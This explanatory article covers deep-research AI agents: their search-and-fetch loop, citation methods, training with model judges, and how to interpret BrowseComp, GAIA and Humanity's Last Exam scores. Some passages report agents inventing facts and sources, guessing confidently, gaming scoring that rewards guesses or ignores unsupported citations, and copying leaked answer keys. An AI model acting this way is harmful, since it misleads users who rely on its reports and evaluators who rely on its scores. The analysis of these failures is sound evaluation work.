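# Deep-research agents: measured performance and citation fidelity

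## What a deep-research agent does between question and report

A deep-research agent is a language model that repeatedly searches the web, opens pages and decides what to do next before writing an answer or a cited report. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity each offer one to the public, and several groups publish open-source versions. The user types a question, waits some minutes and receives a document with links to the sources for its statements. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing deep research* (2025), gave the wait as 5 to 30 minutes.

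Before deep-research agents, chatbots could already look things up using retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches one set of passages that resemble the question and writes an answer from them. A deep-research agent searches many times, basing each search on what the last one found. According to OpenAI's help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, ordinary search suits quick facts, while deep research suits questions that require reading and combining many sources.

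A deep-research report is hard to judge because its user left the reading to the agent. The user has to open the links to check whether they support the report's claims.

### The working loop

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the agent to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search sends a query to a search engine and returns a ranked list of pages, each with a title, a web address and a snippet, usually a line or two of text from the page. A fetch sends one address and returns the text of that page. Each search or fetch is a tool call, a single action the agent takes outside its own text. At step *t*, the model generates its next action from the history *h*ₜ = (*q*, *o*₁…*o*ₜ, *a*₁…*a*ₜ₋₁), where *q* is the question, the *o*s are everything the tools have returned so far and the *a*s are the agent's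 earlier actions.

Commercial agents follow the same cycle but have more tools. OpenAI's could run Python code and read uploaded files from the start. Google's product managers described theirs in December 2025 as an agent that "formulates queries, reads results, identifies knowledge gaps, and searches again", according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2025).

Suppose a user asks whether 30 km/h speed limits have reduced road injuries in European cities. (The pages and figures in this example are invented.) The agent first drafts a plan to find cities that adopted the limit, find their injury counts before and after, and check what else changed in those years. In the current OpenAI and Google products, the user can edit this plan before the search begins.

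The first query is short, such as "30 km/h limit injuries evaluation". Without instructions to the contrary, agents tend to write long, specific queries that return few results. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a June 2025 post by Anthropic, reports that its engineers saw this while building the Research feature of the company's model, Claude, and told the agents to start with broad queries and then narrow them.

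The search returns ten results. One is a city hall press release whose snippet gives a 25 percent fall in injuries. Another is a university evaluation of the same city, whose snippet contains only the authors' names and the method. The agent fetches both pages and finds that the evaluation puts the fall at 10 percent, after allowing for lighter traffic that year. An agent that wrote its report from snippets would have printed 25 percent.

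The agent now needs to keep the figure, the city, the adjustment for traffic and the page's address together. This is hard because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Anthropic's 2025 system cut off whatever exceeded 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so its main agent saved the plan to a separate memory at the start. Agents condense the pages they read into notes, and may then work from the notes alone.

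The notes cover one city and one year, so the agent searches for data on other cities and years. One link is dead, but another leads to a national statistics office with five more years of data. The agent stops when new queries return pages it has already seen.

The loop has no built-in test for when the evidence is sufficient, so developers have had to supply rules of thumb. Anthropic wrote some into its prompts: 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four helper agents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten helpers for complex research. Early versions of its agent sometimes continued after they had enough evidence, or scoured the web for sources that did not exist. Stopping too soon is also a problem. OpenAI found that its agent passed a larger share of an internal set of expert-level tasks when it was allowed more tool calls.

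The agent then writes the report, which Yu and colleagues express as *r* = *f*(*q*, *D*), where *q* is the question, *D* is the evidence the agent has gathered, and *f* is the model. Anything missing from *D* can enter the report only if the model recalls it from training or makes it up. If the agent had skipped the university evaluation, careful writing could not have recovered the 10 percent figure.

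### Claims, citations and support

The finished report might contain this sentence, with a link to the evaluation: "Adjusted for lighter traffic, road injuries in the city fell by 10 percent after the new limit." A claim is a single checkable statement in a report. This sentence contains at least two, the size of the fall and the adjustment for traffic. The citation is the link, together with the implied promise that the linked page supports the claims. A source supports a claim if a reader could conclude from that source alone that the claim is true.

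A source can support a claim without the claim being true. The press release supports the claim that injuries fell by 25 percent because it states that figure, whether or not the figure is accurate. A true statement may also link to a page that never mentions it. Checking citations therefore shows whether the report represents its sources faithfully, but not whether those sources are right.

Systems differ in when they attach the links. OpenAI trained its model to cite specific sentences or passages as it writes. In the 2025 version of Claude's Research, the main agent finished the research first, and a separate citation agent then went through the report and the documents to find places for citations. A link added afterwards points to a passage that matches the sentence, but the sentence may have come from a different passage. Such a link may be good enough for checking the claim, but it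 could mislead a reader trying to reconstruct how the report arrived at it.

### Finding a fact and writing a synthesis

Products sold under this name do two rather different jobs, which Yu and colleagues call deep search and deep research. Deep search looks for a specific fact that is hard to locate. For example, the speed-limit question could become "Which city council passed its 30 km/h limit by one vote in the same year that the city opened a tram line?" The answer is one name, so an examiner who knows it can quickly mark the response right or wrong, however long the search took.

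The question of whether the limits reduced injuries has no such answer key. The agent must reconcile the press release with the evaluation, decide how far results from one city apply to another, and organise the findings clearly. Yu and colleagues list three properties that such a report needs together: grounding in the evidence, consistency across sources, and completeness with respect to the request. A report that accurately cites only the press release is grounded and consistent, but it is incomplete because it omits the better study.

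Deep search and synthesis also fail in different ways. In deep search, an agent may stop too early or overlook an answer already in its results. In synthesis, it may rely on whichever source it found first, or fill a gap in the outline with material it never found. Skill at search helps with synthesis, since a report needs sources, but a search test doesn't measure how well the agent then reconciles and weighs them.

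### How several agents divide the work

A single model can run the whole loop, but many systems split it among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions and context window. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined the three open-source systems that ranked highest in May 2026 on DeepResearch Bench, a test of long reports, and found much the same roles in all three. A searcher condenses search results into snippets and summaries, a researcher turns these into notes with citations, and an orchestrator directs the others and assembles the final report. Some systems add a planner, which drafts the outline. The table compares the two leaders of that ranking, Nvidia's AI-Q and ModelScope's MS-Agent, with Claude's Research as Anthropic described it in 2025.

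| Task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | Claude's Research (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | A planner writes the outline and grading criteria | The orchestrator writes the plan before any search | The lead agent plans and saves the plan to memory |
| Searching and condensing | The searcher summarises all pages from a query together | The searcher summarises one page at a time | Subagents search in parallel and assess the results |
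| Taking notes | The researcher | The researcher | Subagents report findings to the lead agent |
| Writing | The orchestrator assembles and revises the report | A reporter drafts chapter by chapter and the orchestrator revises | The lead agent writes and a citation agent adds links |

For the speed-limit question, an orchestrator might assign each city to a different subagent. Each subagent needs precise instructions. When Anthropic's lead agent gave its subagents little more instruction than to research "the semiconductor shortage", one investigated the 2021 automotive chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

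Splitting the work among several agents lets a system cover more ground. On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 by 90.2 percent. Anthropic's example of a task that favours the team is listing every board member of every information-technology company in the S&P 500, which divides into independent pieces. Its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with about 4 times for a single agent. The comparison is better evidence of coverage on divisible questions than of citation accuracy.

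The agents in a team often run on different models. Hirsch and colleagues report that AI-Q uses a frontier model as planner and orchestrator and a small open-weights model as researcher. MS-Agent uses GPT-5 nano to search, GPT-5 mini to draft and GPT-5 to orchestrate. The strongest model may therefore write about pages using only a weaker model's notes, and both content and citations can get corrupted as they pass between models.

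### How OpenAI trained its agent

OpenAI built its first deep-research model from an early version of its o3 reasoning model and trained it by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes behaviour like that in the high-scoring attempts more likely, so nobody has to write out the correct sequence of searches. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the model learned to search, click, scroll, interpret files, run calculations in Python and reason across many websites from new browsing datasets the company created. OpenAI says in its launch post that the model also learned to backtrack when a line of search failed.

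The tasks ranged from questions with known answers to open-ended assignments, for which OpenAI supplied a rubric listing the criteria a good response should meet. Another language model, which reasoned before giving a verdict, compared each response with the known answer or the rubric.

A model judge is a language model that grades another model's output. Model judges are used in both evaluation and training because having people read long reports is slow and expensive. Anthropic gave its judge a rubric with five criteria: whether claims match the sources, whether the cited sources match the claims, whether the report covers everything requested, whether the sources are good, and whether the agent used its tools sensibly. The judge returned a score between 0 and 1 and a pass or fail. Anthropic considered this the most consistent method it tried and the closest to human judgement. Human testers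 still caught problems that automated tests missed, such as early agents consistently choosing content farms, which are sites written to rank well in search engines, over lower-ranked academic PDFs and personal blogs.

The choice of rubric matters more in training than in testing, because a criterion left out of training is not rewarded and so the model may never learn the behaviour, whereas one left out of a test only goes unmeasured. If a training rubric rewards coverage and fluent prose, and no one opens the links, the model is not penalized for unsupported citations.

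### The products from December 2024 to late 2026

Google launched Deep Research in its Gemini assistant in December 2024 and later brought it to the mobile app for paying subscribers. In *Now you can use Deep Research in Gemini on the go*, Google promised reports on "just about any research topic". OpenAI released a product of the same name on 2 February 2025, at first for its most expensive plan, and Perplexity, an AI search company, released its own Deep Research that month. Anthropic introduced Research on 15 April 2025 in *Claude takes research to new places*, as a beta for some paid plans in the United States, Japan and Brazil. After an upgrade that added company data sources, Claude took 5 to 45 minutes to answer, according to the news site The Decoder.

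The models behind these names have changed repeatedly. In April 2025 OpenAI added a lighter version of deep research, based on o4-mini, which took over automatically once a user had reached the monthly limit on the full version. Two reports from one account in one month could therefore come from different models. On 10 February 2026 OpenAI redesigned the product, adding the editable plan and the option to restrict searches to chosen sites, and moved it to GPT-5.2, according to the same news site's *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents*. The company removed the older mode on 26 March and withdrew the GPT-5.2 models from ChatGPT on 12 June, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. By late November 2026 OpenAI described deep research as running on "the latest models", without naming one, and let users pick an older model instead.

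Google released its agent, built on Gemini 3 Pro, to outside developers in December 2025. On 21 April 2026, it replaced that version with two agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026, *Deep Research Max*). Deep Research is designed for speed and low cost. Deep Research Max uses more computation to search and refine the report, for jobs that can run overnight.

Anthropic offers Research on all its paid plans, and its help page, *Use research on Claude*, names no model either. General agents now produce research reports too. In July 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, a general agent that does research and produces finished reports among other documents. In September, according to its *Release notes*, Anthropic began adding the abilities of Cowork, its own general agent, to every Claude conversation, so that a user can request a report without choosing a mode. A cited report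 in late 2026 may therefore come from a product that is not called deep research, and a test of "ChatGPT deep research" from the spring of 2025 measured a system that OpenAI has since replaced. Any result about these agents needs a date and, where the company discloses it, a model.

### What OpenAI promised and what it conceded

In its launch post, OpenAI promised work "at the level of a research analyst", drawing on hundreds of sources. The company said every output was "fully documented, with clear citations", which made the information easy to check. It also argued that citing each claim turned a quick summary into a "well-documented, verified answer". But a citation only gives the reader a way to verify a claim, and someone still has to open the page and compare it with the claim.

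In the same post, OpenAI conceded that the agent sometimes invented facts or drew wrong inferences, though less often than existing ChatGPT models did in the company's internal evaluations. It also said the agent could have trouble telling authoritative information from rumour, often failed to convey uncertainty accurately, and might make minor formatting errors in citations. OpenAI expected all of this to improve quickly.

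The system card, published three weeks later, has some evidence on these weaknesses. OpenAI tested for invented facts with questions about people and found fewer errors than in its earlier models. It believed the measured error rate was too high because some reference answers were out of date. For example, the agent might correctly name more of a celebrity's children than the answer key did. The evidence on uncertainty comes from a test of social stereotyping in which some questions give too little information to settle the answer. The agent answered 95 percent of the clear questions correctly and 63 percent of the ambiguous ones, where the right response was "Unknown". OpenAI attributed the lower figure to the agent's tendency to pick a definite answer, which it had warned of earlier. These were short multiple-choice questions, so they are only indirect evidence of how the agent expresses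 uncertainty in a long report.

Citations make some of these weaknesses easier to catch than others. If the agent invents a figure and attaches a link, a reader who follows the link can see that the figure isn't there. A rumour is harder to catch because the cited page does contain it. Misplaced confidence is harder still when the source included a caveat, because a reader would have to notice that the report omitted the evaluation's description of its 10 percent as a rough estimate.

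## Reading a BrowseComp score

Developers often publish a BrowseComp score when they launch a model. BrowseComp is a short-answer benchmark of 1,266 questions that OpenAI released in April 2025. Each question asks for one fact that is hard to find on the web but easy to check once found. The benchmark tests deep search rather than report writing. The score is the percentage of questions a system answers correctly, and by late 2026 the best systems scored about 92 percent.

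A BrowseComp score depends on the model and on the test setup, which includes the search engine, the tools, the budget, the number of agents and any blocked sites.

### How the questions work

The writer of a BrowseComp question starts with the answer and works backwards. Suppose the answer is Ines Varga, an obscure novelist invented for this example. The writer takes facts about her from separate web pages and combines them into a question that leaves out her name: "Which novelist trained as a vet, published a first novel in the year that the brewery in the author's home town closed, and later refereed a national chess championship?"

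None of these clues makes a good search query. A search for novelists who trained as vets returns the famous ones, and no page lists novelists by what happened to their local brewery. The agent has to think of candidates, look up each one's home town and discard those who fail a clue. Checking an answer is much quicker, because anyone who has the name can confirm all three clues from three pages.

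One of OpenAI's published examples asks for a fictional character who sometimes addresses the audience, got help from selfless ascetics in his backstory, is known for his humor, and had a television show that aired fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and the 1980s. The answer is Plastic Man. OpenRouter's *BrowseComp*, a results page from a company that sells access to many models, includes a failed attempt at this question. The model made two broad searches, found many characters who address the audience, and used up its search budget before it gave an answer.

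A writer who works backwards from the answer knows that Varga fits the clues, but cannot easily rule out that another novelist does too. An agent that named the other novelist would be marked wrong, so even a perfect searcher might score less than 100 percent.

In OpenRouter's runs, the model returns an explanation, an exact answer and a stated confidence. GPT-4.1 then judges the exact answer against the reference. It accepts "1988 to 1996" for "1988-96" but rejects a different person or thing. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer, a refusal or a missing answer earns none. The explanation and stated confidence don't affect the score.

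### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

The first deep-research systems answered about half of the questions correctly. Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a page that collects published results, listed these averages over three runs in November 2025: 49.7 percent for OpenAI's o3 model, 51.5 for its deep research system, 54.9 for GPT-5 and 68.9 for ChatGPT agent, a later OpenAI product that could also carry out tasks on websites. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 77.9 percent in December 2025, according to Steel.dev's leaderboard of 104 systems.

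The table below tracks the scores through 2026. Some figures come directly from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's September launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. The rest come from two leaderboards, Steel.dev and LLM Reference's *BrowseComp*, which copy them from developers' announcements. In every row the developer tested its own system. Several setups use compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier work when its context fills up and continues from the summary.

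| Reported (2026) | System | Score (%) | Test setup | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7 | One agent with search, page fetching and code; up to 10 million tokens; compaction at 50,000 | Anthropic |
| February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9 | Search, browsing and Python | Steel.dev |
| April | Gemini Deep Research Max | 85.9 | The product itself, with web search | LLM Reference |
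| April | GPT-5.5 Pro | 90.1 | Extra-high reasoning effort | Steel.dev |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0 | One agent with search, page fetching and code; up to 10 million tokens | Steel.dev |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | 93.3 | Several agents | Steel.dev |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4 | One agent | Steel.dev |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 92.2 | Four agents in parallel | Steel.dev |
| July | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 91.2 | Maximum effort; compaction at 300,000 tokens | Steel.dev |
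| July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8 | One agent with search, page fetching and code; up to 10 million tokens; compaction at 200,000 | Steel.dev |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5 | Best result at any effort setting | OpenAI |
| October | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 92.1 | Maximum effort; up to 500 steps; compaction at 200,000 tokens | LLM Reference |
| November | LongCat-2.5 (Meituan) | 91.9 | Search and browsing only; up to 1,024 rounds; a module that verifies answers | LLM Reference |

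BrowseComp scores rose from about 50 percent to 90 percent by April 2026, and then by only two or three points over the rest of the year. OpenAI's score rose by 1.1 points from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. In the same results table, OpenAI's score on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, rose from 18.1 to 41.4 percent. Perhaps the newer model is hardly better at searching, or perhaps BrowseComp has too few hard questions left to show the improvement.

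OpenAI lists a score of 87.4 percent for Claude Fable 5, while Steel.dev lists 88.0 percent from a test by Thinking Machines, another AI company. OpenAI gives no score for Fable 5.1. The top 25 entries at LLM Reference on 20 November 2026 included no score for Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, but that list has gaps and also omits GPT-6 Astra.

A leaderboard's order depends on which setup its maintainer chooses for each model. Steel.dev ranks GPT-5.6 Sol first using its four-agent score, but ranks Claude Mythos 5 ninth using its one-agent score. It mentions Mythos 5's 93.3 percent score, which would have ranked first, only in a note.

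Deep Research Max is also the only deep-research product in the table. The other rows give scores for models run with the tools and budget their developers chose for the test. OpenAI warns that its test runs may produce "slightly different output from production ChatGPT", because the system prompts and available tools differ. A subscriber's report may come from the same model with a much smaller budget.

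### What the search engine contributes

On the open web, testers cannot easily separate an agent's skill from the quality of its search engine. The engine's owner can change the index or the ranking, and outsiders cannot see how the ranking works. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving every agent the same fixed collection of documents. For each question, the collection includes documents that people have confirmed support the answer and others that look relevant but do not support it. Testers can then change one part of the system while keeping the rest fixed.

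GPT-5 answered 55.9 percent of the questions when it searched with BM25, a long-established method that ranks documents by how often they contain the words of the query, with more weight on rare words. When Qwen3-Embedding-8B replaced BM25, GPT-5 answered 70.1 percent and made fewer searches. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a language model that turns the query and each document into lists of numbers and ranks documents by how close their numbers are to the query's, so it can match a query about a "vet" to a page that says "studied veterinary medicine".

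The better retriever therefore added 14.2 points with no change to the model. That is more than the gap between the lowest and highest scores in the table above, although a system that already scores 90 percent has less to gain from a better search engine. The model made a larger difference. With the same BM25 retriever, an open-source agent called Search-R1 scored 3.86 percent, 52 points below GPT-5.

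These percentages do not apply to the open web, where the search engine's index may not include the page with the answer. GPT-5 scored about the same on the original BrowseComp (54.9 percent) and the fixed collection (55.9 percent), but it searched different material in each test.

Scores also vary between commercial search engines. OpenRouter ran Claude Opus 5 with three of them, allowing up to 25 search turns per question. The model scored 89.0 percent with Perplexity, 86.3 with Parallel and 82.2 with Exa.

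### What a larger budget contributes

OpenRouter also varied the number of search turns. The scores below come from runs with Perplexity's search engine at high reasoning effort. The models saw only excerpts from the search results and could not open full pages or run code.

| Search budget | Claude Opus 5 (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | 35.8 | 46.3 |
| 5 turns | 66.5 | 65.2 |
| 25 turns | 89.0 | 82.4 |

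GPT-5.6 Sol leads Claude Opus 5 by more than ten points with one turn, the two are about level with five, and Opus 5 leads by almost seven points with 25. A tester could therefore put either model ahead by choosing the number of turns. The extra searching also raised Opus 5's average price per question from 14 cents with one turn to 99 cents with 25.

OpenRouter says no single search should be enough to answer a BrowseComp question, so a score of 46.3 percent with one turn is surprisingly high. A model with extensive knowledge can guess an answer and use its one turn to check it. Some answers may also have appeared in its training data or on a page that leaks them. Anthropic lowered its own score slightly because of this problem.

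A budget can also be measured in tokens. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored meaningfully higher when the limit rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens per question. Most questions did not need the full limit, and the gain came from the hardest ones. Raising the limit did not improve the score of the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6 scored 20 points higher than Opus 4.5 at equal average token use, so token use alone does not explain the improvement between those models.

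A long search also needs a way to handle a full context window. According to Steel.dev, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B scored 69.0 percent with a simple method that condenses earlier work and 78.6 percent with one that discards the accumulated history. Old notes may lower the score by keeping the model on a failed lead. Stronger models seem to depend less on the method. Kimi K3 scored 90.4 percent with its full million-token context and no compaction, and 91.2 percent with compaction.

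### What several agents and repeated attempts contribute

Adding agents usually raises the score by a few points. According to Steel.dev's figures, the gain was 5.3 points for Claude Mythos 5, 4.2 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's multi-agent version of Opus 4.6 scored 86.6 percent, about 3 points more than the single agent. Its orchestrator could only hand tasks to subagents, each with a context window of 200,000 tokens.

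A team normally uses more tokens than a single agent, so some of the gain may come from extra searching rather than from dividing the work. The gains are far smaller than the one Anthropic reported in 2025 on its internal research tasks. BrowseComp questions may be harder to divide, because the agent often needs the answer to one clue before it can follow the next. Systems that already score above 80 percent also have less room to improve.

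Developers can also let a system try each question several times, and the score then depends heavily on how they count the attempts. A measure called pass@*k* gives credit if at least one of *k* attempts is right. It suits research on what a model can sometimes do, but a user with five different answers and no answer key would not know which to believe. Another method is to take the most common answer, which a user can do without a key.

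If each of three independent attempts has a 60 percent chance of success, at least one is correct 93.6 percent of the time (1 − 0.4³), but two or more are correct only 64.8 percent of the time. The same system could therefore get either score, depending on whether one correct attempt is enough or a majority is required.

In practice, attempts are far from independent, since a system that fails a task once will often fail it again. Anthropic reported that on WebArena, a test in which agents complete tasks on copies of websites, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 68.0 percent of the tasks in one attempt and 74.0 percent when one success in five attempts was enough. Five independent attempts, each with a 68 percent chance of success on every task, would have reached 99.7 percent.

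### The margin of error

Two systems' scores can also differ by chance, even when their setups are identical. If a system has probability *p* of answering a question of this kind correctly, its score on *n* questions has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 92 percent on all 1,266 questions, that is √(0.92 × 0.08/1,266), or 0.76 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95 percent margin of about 1.5 points either way, so a score of 92 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 90.5 to 93.5 percent.

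Two systems that score 92.5 and 92.2 percent answered 1,171 and 1,167 questions correctly, and a difference of four is too small to show that one is better. Because both took the same test, only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong matter to the comparison. If there were just four of these, the higher scorer got all four right. Two equally good systems would still produce a split that lopsided one time in eight (2 × ½⁴), and statisticians usually want less than one in twenty before they call a difference real. If there were 100 such questions, the split would be 52 to 48, which is even weaker evidence.

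Five systems in the table of scores fall between 91.2 and 92.2 percent, a range of about 13 questions. Each missed about 100 questions. If two of them had half of their misses in common, there would be about 100 questions that only one of them got right, and a lead would have to be about 20 questions, or 1.5 points, to be distinguishable from chance. Their published order is therefore weak evidence of which one searches best.

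Many tests use only some of the questions, which widens the margin of error. OpenRouter's score of 89.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 comes from 573 questions, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 86.2 to 91.3. With an interval that wide, Perplexity's 2.7-point lead over Parallel could be due to chance, but its 6.8-point lead over Exa is large enough to be real. OpenRouter tested GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own search engine on only 99 questions, so its score of 77.8 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points.

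The formula accounts only for chance variation in the questions and attempts, not for a larger budget or the choice of which run to publish. OpenAI reports the highest score across effort settings, and the highest of several scores tends to be inflated by luck. Averaging several runs avoids that bias.

### Searching for an answer that exists

A system that scores above 90 percent can work through many failed leads, reject candidates that miss a clue and recognise the one that fits. OpenAI's deep research did this only about half the time in 2025. For someone trying to identify a half-remembered paper or the maker of an old machine part, the score is a fair guide if their product has a budget close to the one in the test.

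Every BrowseComp question has an answer, and the clues let the agent recognise it. Researchers often lack this help. The user who asked whether 30 km/h limits reduced injuries supplied no such clues, so the agent had to decide when the evidence was good enough.

The scoring also rewards guessing. A wrong answer and an admission of failure both score zero, so an agent that is only 10 percent sure of a name should still give it. If unanswerable questions made up a fifth of the test, a system that always gives a name and is right on 92 percent of the answerable questions would score 73.6 percent. Another system with the same accuracy on answerable questions might recognise the unanswerable ones and keep most of its score. On the current test, both would score 92 percent.

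BrowseComp does not test synthesis or citation. The judge compares only the final answer with the reference answer, so an agent could give the correct answer, cite a page that never mentions it, and still get full marks. Only a separate check of the cited pages can show whether extra searching makes an agent's citations better or worse.

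## Reading GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam scores, and checking for leaked answers

When OpenAI launched deep research in February 2025, BrowseComp did not yet exist, and the company reported scores on two other short-answer benchmarks, GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam. GAIA consists of everyday research tasks that take several steps, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level academic questions. Both are scored by comparing a brief answer with an answer key. Errors in the key can lower an agent's score because correct answers lose marks, and a leaked key can raise it because the agent can copy answers instead of working them out.

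### GAIA's questions and levels

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that people find simple but tedious. One of the easiest is how many patients enrolled in a 2018 clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website. One of the hardest starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent has to identify the astronaut who looks smaller, find that person's NASA astronaut group, and work out which member of the group spent the least time in space, excluding those who never flew. The answer is that member's surname and time in space in minutes.

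GAIA sorts its questions into three levels, mainly by how many steps and tools the annotators needed to answer them. A short program marks each answer by standardizing its format and comparing it with the key. An agent that finds the right astronaut but reports hours instead of minutes gets no credit.

The table sets the results of GAIA's human annotators beside the ones OpenAI published for deep research.

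| Level | Questions | Typical work | People (%) | People's average time (minutes) | Deep research, one attempt (%) | Deep research, consensus of 64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | Up to 5 steps, at most one tool | 93.9 | 6.8 | 74.29 | 78.66 |
| 2 | 245 | About 5 to 10 steps, several tools | 91.8 | 10.5 | 69.06 | 73.21 |
| 3 | 75 | Any number of steps and tools | 87.3 | 17.7 | 47.60 | 58.03 |
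| All | 466 | | 92 | | 67.36 | 72.57 |

In 2023 the best system that Mialon and colleagues tried, GPT-4 with plugins chosen by hand, scored 15 percent. The human score of 92 percent is slightly inflated. Two new annotators checked each question, and the human average excludes questions where neither agreed with the writer, because the researchers counted those as invalid.

### One attempt or 64

OpenAI's two overall scores come from the same system. It scored 67.36 percent when it tried each question once, and 72.57 percent when it tried each question 64 times and OpenAI graded its most common answer.

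Suppose the agent finds the right enrolment figure for the acne trial in 28 of 64 attempts and gives different wrong figures in the other 36. A single attempt has a 44 percent chance of being right, but the consensus answer earns full marks. Consensus can also lower the score, because if the agent misreads the table the same way in 40 attempts and gets it right in 24, the consensus answer is wrong.

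Consensus added about 4 points at Levels 1 and 2 and 10.4 points at Level 3, where the agent evidently found many right answers, but not reliably. A subscriber gets one attempt per question asked, so the single-attempt score of 67.36 percent is the better guide to the product. Reports on other agents may use pass@*k*, which counts a question as correct if any of *k* attempts succeeds. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a technical report on an agent built for GAIA, names pass@*k* as the main metric, although most of its results use a single attempt.

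OpenAI did not specify which GAIA questions it used, but it probably used the ones with public answers. Mialon and colleagues released the answers to 166 questions (later users count 165) and withheld the other 300. The earlier record in OpenAI's table, 63.64 percent, equals 105 out of 165, and no whole number out of 300 gives that percentage. If OpenAI did use the public questions, its lead over the earlier record was about six questions, and the margin of error on its score was about 7 points either way. The earlier record at Level 3, 42.31 percent, equals 11 out of 26, so the 10.4-point gain from consensus at that level amounts to fewer than three questions.

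*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives GAIA results for 14 models on the same 165 questions. The highest score was 64.8 percent, for Claude Opus 4 at high reasoning effort, below what OpenAI had reported months earlier. The models ran inside one of two general-purpose agent programs, and the choice mattered. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 58.2 percent at low effort in one program and 55.8 percent at high effort in the other, and the second run cost two and a half times as much.

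GPT-5, the newest of the leading models in those results, dates from August 2025, so the results don't show how the agents of late 2026 rank. A new score on the public questions would also be hard to interpret, because the answers have been circulating online since at least February 2025.

### What Humanity's Last Exam asks

The non-profit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, built Humanity's Last Exam because models had begun to score above 90 percent on older academic tests. The exam has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects, with an emphasis on mathematics (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). About 24 percent are multiple choice and the rest need a short exact answer; about 14 percent include an image. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another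 describes a random process on a network and asks on which kinds of network it settles into a uniform distribution.

Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, wrote questions for Humanity's Last Exam and competed for a share of a $500,000 prize pool. The organisers first tested each question on several leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly, with some allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this screening and went to human experts for review.

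The rules required questions that an agent could not answer by simple retrieval. Search can still help, since an anatomy paper might describe the hummingbird's tendons and a textbook might contain the theorem needed for the network question. But the agent must still recognise that the theorem applies and work out which networks meet its conditions, and reading more pages does not help if it misunderstands the problem.

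### Scores with and without tools

OpenAI reported that deep research scored 26.6 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, and the next-best model in its table scored 13.0 percent. Deep research could browse and run Python, according to a footnote, while the other models worked without those tools.

The comparison also favoured deep research because of how the exam's questions were chosen. The organisers screened submissions with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all of which appear in OpenAI's table, and removed questions that these models could answer. The three models' low scores are therefore partly a product of the exam's design, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge. Deep research ran on an early version of o3, which was not used in the screening.

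Later results come closer to showing what tools add. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes scores for xAI's Grok 4 with and without web access. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic published the score with tools, and the score without tools comes from *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used only the questions without images and describes no search or code tools in its setup.

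| System | Date of result | Tools | Score (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | February 2025 | None | 9.1 | OpenAI |
| o3-mini (high) | February 2025 | None; text questions only | 13.0 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI deep research | February 2025 | Browsing and Python | 26.6 | OpenAI |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | None | 25.4 | Wang and colleagues |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | Web access | 38.6 | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | None described; text questions only | 33.4 | Zhai and colleagues |
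| Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | None described; text questions only | 40.4 | Zhai and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | None described; text questions only | 39.0 | Zhai and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Search, page fetching and code; up to 3 million tokens | 53.0 | Anthropic |

Tools added about 13 points to Grok 4's score and about 14 to Claude Opus 4.6's, although the two Opus scores come from different testers and slightly different sets of questions. Some of the Opus 4.6 gain may come from running code or from the large token budget rather than from search. By early 2026, the best models scored higher without tools than OpenAI's deep research had scored with tools a year earlier.

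Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Claude Opus 5, so 53.0 percent does not show what the best models could do in late 2026. OpenAI's 26.6 percent is hard to compare with later scores because the exam had more than 3,000 questions before the organisers cut it to 2,500.

### How a wrong key lowers an honest score

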